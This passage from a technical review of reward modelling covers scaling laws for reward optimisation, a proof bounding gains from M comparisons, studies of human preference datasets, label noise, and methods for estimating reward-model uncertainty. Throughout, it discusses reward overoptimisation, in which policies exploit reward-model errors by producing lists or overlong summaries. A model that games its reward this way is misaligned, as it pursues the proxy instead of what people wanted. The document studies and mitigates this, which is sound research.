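Gao and colleagues also suspected, and found weak evidence, that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, even if they differed in size and training data. If this held in general, developers could judge robustness without training a policy, but the robot experiments cast doubt on it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also gives reason for doubt. Its experiments trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that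 reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of pairs. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak score under the gold judge. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause, and a small follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive.

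### A ceiling on the gain from M comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a formula for data size, which Gao and colleagues lacked. It starts from a simple model in which the gold reward of every response is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p roughly measures how much data about one prompt help with another. The learner sees labels for M pairs of responses, and the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards. It then receives a prompt and picks a suitable response.

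The base policy picks without knowing the rewards, so it earns μ on average. Call the expected improvement over μ the gain. For any policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most K,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ and picking it gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of Z, where Z is how far the highest reward among the suitable compared responses is above μ, or zero if none is above μ.

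On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable. To bound the best of them, take any positive number t. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all these responses, and each exponential averages e^(t²σ²/2),

average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, e raised to t times the average of Z is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

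average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). It grows slowly because very high values of a normal distribution are so rare that adding many more candidates raises the best value only a little.

The limit in terms of K has a similar proof. A standard inequality for the KL divergence shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing this over t gives σ × √(2K). This matches Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula, in which the gold reward is roughly proportional to d when d is small.

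If p = 1 and K is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The same ceiling applies to a learner that knows the exact gold reward of every compared response, so cleaner labels can't raise it.

The researchers also prove that a learner can get reasonably close to the ceiling. Their learner compares every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) responses, ranks the responses by the share of comparisons won, and chooses the top suitable one. The gain has the same form with √M in place of M, which roughly halves the logarithm and reduces the gain by a factor of √2 when M is very large. Noisy labels cause ranking errors, but the resulting loss shrinks to zero as M grows. The proven bound on this loss is extremely conservative. If the noise is on the same scale as the spread of gold rewards, the bound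 falls below σ only after more than 10⁷⁰ comparisons.

In the theorem's proof, each response's score is its posterior mean, the average of the gold-reward values still plausible given the labels. A response that nobody compared gets the score μ. With these scores, a policy's expected learned reward equals its expected gold reward, so optimising harder never lowers the gold reward on average. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why gold reward falls. Overoptimisation requires a reward model that scores some responses higher than the evidence justifies, and an ordinary trained network can do so because it outputs a single number however little evidence it has.

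### Testing the formula

A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses from a fixed 4-billion-parameter language model. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 unseen prompts, applied best-of-N for a range of values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward across those values. They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty.

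The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold reward each curve explains (R²) for seven of the ten conditions. Each fit uses ten datasets of different sizes and has two free parameters. In the noisy conditions, Bradley–Terry noise changed about a third of the labels.

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
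| 0.6B | noiseless | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the other three conditions, which are all noiseless, the square root of the logarithm explains 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7B model with either method, and 97.2% for the 4B model with best-of-N.

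The results clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M, but they give much weaker evidence on whether it follows √(log M) or log M. For the smallest reward model, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two, and log M fits the noisy results slightly better. For the two larger models, the tests favour √(log M) when labels are noiseless. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two curves are almost linear functions of each other (R² = 0.998), so they are hard to distinguish in this range. Even another thousandfold increase in data would separate them only modestly, adding 85% of the improvement already seen if √(log M) is right and 111% if log M is.

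Neither curve can continue forever in this experiment, because no method can beat the best of the 8,192 responses to each prompt. The researchers compared only curves that grow without limit. A curve that levels off might fit just as well and would give very different forecasts for large datasets.

The result is harder to interpret because the numbers of prompts and training steps rose along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore can't show what 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would have achieved. The researchers made one pass through the data in batches of 600, so the reward model trained on 600 comparisons took a single step. Gao and colleagues' control suggests that extra passes would not have helped much, but they tested this only with 2,000 comparisons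 and different models.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, held the number of comparisons at 40,000 and used a gold model to label pairs of responses to either the same prompt or different prompts. Comparisons across prompts led to higher gold reward under best-of-500. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, because same-prompt comparisons then often produced a useless reward model. It mostly disappeared when same-prompt pairs consisted of the best and worst of ten responses. Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage to larger reward gaps between responses to different prompts, which make labels more reliable. The greater variety of feature differences may also contribute. A gold model can score any two responses on one scale, but people might find it strange to compare responses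 to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation.

The formula describes the gain well over the range tested, but the fit gives little support to the theorem's explanation of why the gain grows slowly. Taken literally, the theorem's model predicts zero gain in this experiment, because none of the test responses came from the training comparisons. Even on the training responses, it predicts no growth with M, because each response appeared in only one comparison, and the winner of a single comparison is on average just 0.56σ above μ, however many other pairs are compared. The gains on new prompts must have come from features that new responses share with old ones, which the model represents only through the single number p.

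### Why error can fall quickly while the gain rises slowly

In the theorems for known features, the distance between the learned reward and the true one falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. This is consistent with a gain that grows only as √(log M), because the gain is in the quality of the chosen response. That quality depends on how good the available responses are as well as on how accurately the reward model ranks them.

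For example, suppose gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the learned reward adds independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. The best of 1,000 responses by learned reward then has an average gold reward of 2.29. If the errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, a hundred times as much data cuts their standard deviation to 0.1 and raises the average to 3.23. Another hundredfold increase cuts it to 0.01 but raises the average only to 3.24, because even a perfect reward model would average 3.24 with 1,000 responses. Choosing from 10,000 responses would raise the average to 3.85.

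Both laws appear in the proof for noisy labels. It compares each of m responses with the m − 1 others, so the error in each response's share of wins falls roughly as 1/√m. The reward of the best response rises as √(log m).

### How much to optimise

The theorem suggests letting the KL budget K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget falls short of what the comparisons could support, while a larger one risks overoptimisation without raising the ceiling. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so N can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. If gold reward peaks at N = 100 with 10,000 comparisons, the rule suggests trying about N = 1,000 with 100,000 comparisons, which raises the KL divergence from 3.6 to 5.9.

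The rule doesn't give the budget itself, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. A developer has to find the peak at one dataset size and scale from there, which without a gold model requires fresh human judgements of the optimised responses. The published fits don't test the rule directly, since they concern the height of the peak and not the N at which it occurs. The researchers found each peak using the gold reward, so their results show what perfect stopping would achieve.

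The rule also assumes that new comparisons are as relevant to future prompts as the old ones. If a developer collects ten times as many comparisons on the same few prompts, M rises tenfold but the data cover no more prompts than before. Raising N tenfold would then give the policy ten times as many chances to find a response that the reward model overrates.

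## Evidence from human preference datasets

When people make the comparisons, there is no gold reward against which to grade the learned reward model, so researchers usually measure its accuracy on held-out labels, where guessing gives 50%. Many public datasets also contain labels from AI systems, so it matters who judged the pairs in each one.

### What doubling the data adds

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They found that each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, according to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024). At that rate, raising accuracy by ten points would take roughly 550 times as much data.

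Shen and colleagues then measured the effect on four datasets with between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons. People labelled HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers) and the LMSYS arena votes, in which website users choose between two chatbots' answers. People also labelled the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, with help from AI in its later versions. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

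PKU-SafeRLHF had the largest average gain, between 2.4 and 4.7 points per doubling depending on the language model behind the reward model. Larger language models gained less from each doubling.

These figures are for test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, more training data often did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. In one case, a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that anyone who publishes a dataset should report how much better reward models perform when trained on all of it rather than on the first 10–25%.

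### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, avoided the cost of annotation by using existing votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They took about 15 million pairs of replies to the same question and labelled the reply with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and tracked the logistic loss on twelve test sets as the number of training pairs grew.

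| Test sets | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and off-topic or incomplete answers (3 sets) | improved | improved | improved |
| Telling right answers from wrong ones (6 sets) | improved on none | improved weakly on two, got worse on harder ones | improved on all |
| Predicting the preferences of users, trained annotators and GPT-4 (3 sets) | no improvement | no improvement | no improvement |

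Length explains much of what the models learned early on. On held-out forum pairs where the longer reply had won, accuracy quickly reached 82% and stayed about there. Where the shorter reply had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Pairs won by the shorter reply help separate length from quality, much as a route that trades speed against clearance would separate the robot owner's two weights. They are a minority on StackExchange, but more data from the same forums included more of them, so it helped.

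Wang and colleagues suspect that style also explains part of the failure on preferences. Users and GPT-4 tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, while the forum-trained models came to rely less on length. When they adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of these tests, but more data still didn't help. The adjustment hardly changed the result on HelpSteer2, a dataset labelled by trained annotators, so style probably doesn't explain the failure there.

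Rankings can improve even when the loss stays flat or rises. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a predicted probability of 70% gives an average loss of 0.61. A prediction of 95% ranks the two answers in the same order but gives a loss of 0.93.

The choice of judge also matters. Wang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses and had AI judges grade the winners. The 72B model did best on the AlpacaEval benchmark after 600,000 forum pairs, but kept improving on Arena Hard until 10 million. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, whereas AlpacaEval's unadjusted scores correlate strongly with response length.

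Training on the forum votes also helped prepare models for training on other comparisons. The table gives the 72B model's style-adjusted accuracy after further training on three datasets. The RLHFlow collection combines labels from people and AI systems.

| Further training | Mathematics, no forum votes | Mathematics, with forum votes | Arena votes, no forum votes | Arena votes, with forum votes |
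|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs (people) | 69.9% | 77.2% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs (AI) | 72.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs (both) | 79.4% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The benefit shrank as the later dataset grew, though the three datasets differ in more than size.

The source of the votes also mattered. A 7B model trained on 800,000 pairs scored 84.4% on RewardBench when the pairs came from StackExchange, 77.0% when they came from Reddit, and 69.0% when they came from Quora. The subject of the questions mattered little. Votes from StackExchange's mathematics board alone predicted arena votes as well as votes from the whole network (62.9% against 62.8%), so a dataset can apparently leave out most topics and still cover many of the feature differences that matter for those topics.

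### Twenty-six million curated pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models, and the final labels come from both people and AI systems.

The curation had two stages. In the first, annotators checked pairs with the help of search engines and AI tools, and language models labelled further pairs after seeing similar human-checked examples. This stage ran for eight rounds, each focused on pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, reward models and language models sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. People verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs in the curated set. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for nine months, they would have verified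 closer to 100,000.

The table compares three reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The group trained the 80,000-pair model earlier, on the dataset that the curation later started from. The largest dataset adds pairs that the curation had rejected, with their labels reversed.

| Test | 80,000 pairs | 26 million | Up to 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
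| RewardBench v2, a harder successor | 71.8% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| Arena votes | 62.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Right against wrong answers | 62.5% | 83.4% | 87.2% |
| Right answers against better-styled wrong ones | 49.3% | 86.5% | 93.5% |

Every score rose, and resistance to style bias rose most. Increasing the data from 26 million to 40 million preference pairs helped some abilities more than others. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.7% in coding but stayed at 89.3% in mathematics. Accuracy in checking whether an answer follows exact instructions rose only from 66.2% to 67.8%.

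The number of pairs alone doesn't explain these gains. The next table shows scores averaged over several benchmarks as the pool grew from 80,000 pairs to roughly a million during the first stage of curation in an early version of the dataset.

| Treatment of the data | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
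| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

The extra pairs added about two points with their original labels. Another 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the score above the starting model's. A training run on curated data passed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after only 290,000 pairs. The rounds also selected pairs on which the reward model was weak, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better labels from that of better-chosen pairs.

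The curated data raised accuracy on arena votes by 15 points, whereas 15 million forum votes had not steadily improved it. Users' preferences can therefore be learned, at least in part, from suitable comparisons. Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on each of 39 public datasets. The model trained on a set of 100,000 arena votes predicted other arena votes most accurately, at 69.4%, but averaged only 61.7% over seven benchmarks. The model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4% over those benchmarks, and one trained on all 39 datasets combined averaged 68.9%.

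One of the 39 datasets, made up of human judgements about harmlessness, scored 41.9% on arena votes, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because its labels favour cautious answers and refusals, which chatbot users mostly dislike.

### Ten thousand pairs from each of four sources

Pukdee and colleagues varied only the source of the comparisons, taking 10,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and SHP, whose preferences are inferred from people's votes on Reddit replies. They fitted a reward to each sample as a weighted sum of features computed by an 8-billion-parameter language model, then tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Connectivity here measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter on the test pairs.

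| Training data | Typical reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Neither reward gaps nor connectivity alone explains the ranking. SHP ranks second despite having the smallest reward gaps, and it ranks below UltraFeedback despite having the highest connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy needs both. Their explanation is plausible, but two quantities can easily fit four results. The gaps also come from the fitted reward models, while the theorem concerns gaps in the true reward. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test set came from the same source.

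The test labels came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so the accuracies measure agreement with another reward model. In Liu and colleagues' own check, that model's preferences matched people's on 81.2% of pairs. Its training data also drew on public preference datasets, probably including UltraFeedback, which may have biased the labels towards the kinds of answers preferred in UltraFeedback.

### Wrong labels and similar answers

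Shen and colleagues tested how much label noise reward models tolerate by randomly flipping some of the labels in their four datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and the researchers called all four datasets extremely tolerant of noise.

These percentages understate the loss because random guessing already scores 50%. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 78.9% of it gives an accuracy of about 55%, so the model's advantage over guessing falls from 20 percentage points to about 5. Keeping 95.4% gives an accuracy of about 67%.

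Reward learning should tolerate some random label flips. Flipping each label with probability p changes the probability of a choice from q to p + (1 − 2p)q. With p = 0.3, a 90% preference becomes a 66% preference, but the same option remains more popular, so unlimited data would still give the right order. With finite data, each label on a closely matched pair has (1 − 2p)² = 0.16 times as much Fisher information as before, so the same precision takes about six times as many comparisons.

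Flipping also pushed the predicted probabilities towards 50%. Because the original reward model had been overconfident, this reduced the calibration error on UltraFeedback (the typical mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) from 0.183 to 0.086.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether pairs of very different responses are more informative, by building training sets from pairs whose responses were less similar. For the same number of pairs, these sets often beat random samples with a 350-million-parameter model but made little difference with models of a billion parameters or more. Similarity of wording is probably too crude a measure, because two answers that differ only in a single digit can still differ in the one feature that matters.

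Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) varied the quantity and quality of labels together in a larger study, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their work on comparisons across prompts. They used gold reward models instead of people to label responses to prompts from HH-RLHF. They ran more than 12,000 setups, with 5,000 to 40,000 labels and error rates from 5% to 38%, and graded each reward model by the gold reward of the response it ranked highest out of 500.

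One study compared the Bradley–Terry model with a classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison without looking at its opponent. Bradley–Terry performed better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The classifier's performance fell less as errors increased, and it improved more consistently as labels were added. How much a given number of comparisons improves a reward model therefore depends on the fitting method as well as the data, though the two methods might compare differently with human labels.

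### The ceiling on accuracy

Even a perfect reward model can't predict every human label, because people disagree. Suppose a share m of annotators would choose the more popular response in a pair. A reward model that ranks the pair correctly matches a random annotator's label with probability m, and two random annotators agree with probability m² + (1 − m)².

According to Shen and colleagues, annotators of general instruction tasks for InstructGPT agreed 73% of the time. If the probability m that an annotator chooses the majority's preferred response is the same for every pair, then m = 0.84, and no reward model can exceed 84% accuracy on single labels. If annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit is 73%. Other mixtures give limits in between, so a developer can't determine from the agreement rate alone how much a reward model could still improve.

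The ceiling also depends on how people make the labels. With m = 0.84, a majority vote of three annotators raises it to 93%, even though the preferences and responses don't change. Tools can raise it too. In Liu and colleagues' study, people without AI tools matched the carefully checked labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while language models guided by similar human-checked examples matched them on 93% and 84%, respectively. Some of the apparent disagreement was therefore error that better checking could remove.

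Majority labels hide disagreement among annotators. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only as a small reward gap. An even split between two groups with strong opposing views therefore looks the same as general indifference.

Their alternative gives each response a mean reward and a variance. This creates a new ambiguity that more comparisons can't resolve, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that labels recording whether each response's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds can resolve it.

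### Why a reward model at the ceiling may still be wrong

A reward model that reaches the ceiling orders the test pairs as well as anyone could, but this doesn't show that the data determine the reward function. In the robot dataset where speed and clearance always rise together, weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both reach the 73% ceiling, although they give different rewards to the new route past the vase. Weights of (10, 0) reach it too, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap.

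A larger test set from the same source would lack the same kinds of pair. If a kind of pair is rare rather than absent, the error can in principle be detected but is easy to miss. Suppose one pair in 1,000 depends on a feature whose weight has the wrong sign. Ranking all those pairs wrongly lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the standard error of an accuracy near 75% on 1,000 test pairs is 1.4 points. A policy trained on the reward model could still produce responses with that feature all the time.

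Test pairs from elsewhere can reveal gaps of this kind, as RewardBench did for the datasets in Shen and colleagues' study, but any one benchmark covers only some of them. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently come with higher scores on seven newer benchmarks. A low score on an outside benchmark is also ambiguous, because its annotators may have different preferences from those who labelled the training data. The harmlessness dataset's score of 41.9% on arena votes probably reflects such a difference, and more judgements about harmlessness would not have raised it.

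## Tests of methods that estimate a reward model's uncertainty

A reward model gives every response a single score, whether or not anyone has compared responses like it. Researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty to find out which scores are based on little evidence. Most either train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ, or compute an approximate posterior over the weights of one model's last layer.

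### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, researchers train several reward models on the same comparisons but randomly vary something else, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. They use the average of the models' scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the estimate of uncertainty.

In the robot dataset where every pair differs by one unit in both speed and clearance, each comparison moves the two weights by the same amount, so ordinary training never changes the difference between them. An ensemble member that starts with weights of (0.6, −0.2) ends near (0.9, 0.1), and one that starts at (−0.3, 0.3) ends near (0.2, 0.8). Both predict the same reward gap for every pair in the data, but they predict gaps of 4 and −3 for the new route past the vase, where the feature difference is (5, −5). Their predictions should differ here because the data don't determine this gap.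 But if every member starts at (0, 0), they all end near (0.5, 0.5), and the spread of their predictions for the new route is zero.

The spread in an uncovered direction therefore comes entirely from the starting weights. A penalty on large weights would shrink this spread too, because it pulls the two weights towards each other in every member. *RewardUQ* instead penalises each ensemble member for moving away from its own random starting point.

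The members' scores also need a common zero before their spread can measure uncertainty, because comparisons don't determine the constant in a reward. If one member gives a route a score of 2 and another gives it 102, the standard deviation is 71 even if they agree about every comparison. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or minimum across members is meaningless if their constants differ. They add a small multiple of (r(A) + r(B))² to the loss for each pair, which pulls the average of the two scores towards zero.

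*RewardUQ* calls this term crucial, but its search for the best settings turned the term off for three of ten starting models. All three used the penalty for moving away from the starting point, which may have kept the constants from drifting. Measuring the spread of reward gaps instead of single scores avoids the problem, because the constants cancel.

### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features in a network's last layer and leaves the features themselves fixed. Before any comparison, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The posterior is not exactly normal, so the method approximates it by a normal distribution centred on the most probable weights, with the same curvature there. The covariance of this distribution is H⁻¹, where

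H = λI + the sum over all comparisons of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here xᵢ is the feature difference of the i-th pair and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the choice. The vector z holds the features of a response, or the feature difference of a new pair if we want the uncertainty about a reward gap.

Each comparison adds certainty only along its own feature difference. If x is the feature difference of one more comparison, the squared uncertainty about z falls by

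p(1 − p)(zᵀH⁻¹x)² / (1 + p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x)

provided the predicted probabilities for the old pairs stay the same. The fall is zero when zᵀH⁻¹x is zero. For an uncovered direction u, every xᵢ · u is zero, so Hu = λu and uᵀH⁻¹u = (u · u)/λ. This is exactly the prior variance, however many comparisons there are.

The table applies the formula to the robot dataset, with λ = 1 and a predicted gap of 1 on the compared pairs.

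| Comparisons with difference (1, 1) | Uncertainty about another such pair | Uncertainty about the new route, (5, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 7.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 7.07 |

A single comparison of the new route with the usual one would cut the 7.07 to about 3.7.

The size of the uncertainty in an uncovered direction depends on λ, and the data can't determine the right λ for that direction. *RewardUQ* tried values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which correspond to prior standard deviations between 3 and 32. It chose among them using held-out pairs from the training source, but these pairs hardly involve the uncovered directions.

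Its version of the method also leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so that H doesn't need recomputing each time the weights change. The factor is at most 0.25, so leaving it out at least halves the estimated uncertainty wherever the data outweigh the prior. With this shortcut, one comparison of the new route would appear to reduce the uncertainty to 0.99 instead of 3.7.

### Four methods on one benchmark

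Earlier studies mostly picked one method and judged it by its effect on some later task. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four side by side:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that read the features of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added throughout the language model
- dropout, which randomly switches off some of the last-layer features, repeated 20 times on a model trained with direct preference optimisation
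- a Bayesian linear head.

The training sets were UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons), an earlier Skywork dataset (77,000) and the comparisons behind the language model Tulu 3 (273,000). The researchers started from either general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which other researchers had already trained on 26 million preference pairs. They tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the cost. All final tests used RewardBench.

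Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

score = (confident and right)/(right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong)/(wrong + 0.2 × right)

For example, suppose a model orders 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and is confident about 600 of those and 50 of the 200 it gets wrong. It scores 0.58. It would score 0.40 if it were confident about every pair.

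The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but it scored below the ensemble of small networks when trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. The two methods that rely on frozen features did much better when built on a Skywork model. When built on a general model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

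It's hard to say how much of the Skywork advantage comes from better uncertainty estimates. The Skywork models had already learned from hundreds of times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains, so less uncertainty remained.

Most methods were reasonably well calibrated. The predicted probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points, and the upper bounds fell below the observed frequencies by less than 4 points on average. One exception was the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter model, whose bounds became much less reliable.

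Good calibration, like high accuracy, is weak evidence about coverage. An interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value, and a model with the wrong weights can still be perfectly calibrated on every compared pair.

The definition of confidence is also flawed, because it depends on whether the intervals for two scores overlap and not on the uncertainty about their difference. After the 100 comparisons in the table, two routes with features (20, 20) and (19, 19) have a reward gap of 1, and under the paper's version of the Bayesian head the uncertainty about that gap is only 0.10. The pair would still count as unconfident, because the uncertainties about the separate scores are 2.0 and 1.9 and the intervals overlap. Most of the uncertainty about each score comes from features the routes share, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

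The researchers didn't train any policies because they wanted to assess the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. Their results therefore don't show whether the estimates remain useful when a policy is trained to get high scores from the reward model.

### When the members are wrong together

Developers almost always build the members of an ensemble from one pretrained language model, so the members may make the same mistakes. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, raised this objection after getting poor results with ensembles of reward models for summaries. For a direct test, they trained one model on all the human comparisons, treated its predictions as the true choice probabilities, and trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from those probabilities.

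The rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, or about 13% of the variance. The predicted probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated against human labels. Using the spread to choose which pairs to label was no better than choosing at random.

The low correlation alone is weaker evidence against the estimators than it looks. Suppose prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation twice as large for half of the predictions as for the rest. Even an estimator that correctly identified the half each prediction belongs to would have a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the size of the errors, because many uncertain predictions turn out nearly right by chance. Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates of variance. With normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of the variance is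 100% for three members and 22% for 42, which may explain part of the improvement with ensemble size.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the objection about shared pretraining more directly. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each task's preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

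The reward models disagreed much more once someone optimised against them. Two models with different pretraining usually picked different best responses out of 16. Models that shared a reward model's pretraining scored its top choices higher than other models did, so the related models shared some of its errors.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also worked better. Reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the results. The chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members didn't. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores eventually fell most often with single reward models and least often with varied pretraining. Scores from Google's PaLM 2, which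 was not trained on the comparisons, fell more often than the larger model's, which suggests that the larger model shared some of the ensemble's errors.

Reward models in an ensemble shared some failures even when their pretraining varied. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning about half the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original text. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers.

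The lists and the longer summaries probably have different causes. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected summaries, so the labels contained little direct evidence for rewarding them, and the ensemble members must have learned to do so by generalizing in the same way. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and the members all extended this trend far beyond the lengths in the data.

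A short calculation shows why adding members doesn't help with shared errors. Let each member's error on a response have variance σ², and let any two members' errors have correlation ρ. Then, for K members,

expected variance between members = σ² × (1 − ρ)

variance of the average score's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With ρ = 0.8 and five members, the spread is about 0.45σ, but the typical error of the average score is 0.92σ. Infinitely many members would reduce the error only to 0.89σ, still twice the spread.

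Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for policies trained with a KL penalty. If the members' errors are unbiased, the policy trained on the ensemble's average reward approaches the one the gold reward would produce as the ensemble grows. If the members share an error, averaging doesn't remove it, which they offer as an explanation for Eisenstein and colleagues' findings. The proof doesn't show how to obtain members without shared errors. The methods in *RewardUQ* don't either, because each builds its estimate on one pretrained model.

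### Penalising uncertain rewards

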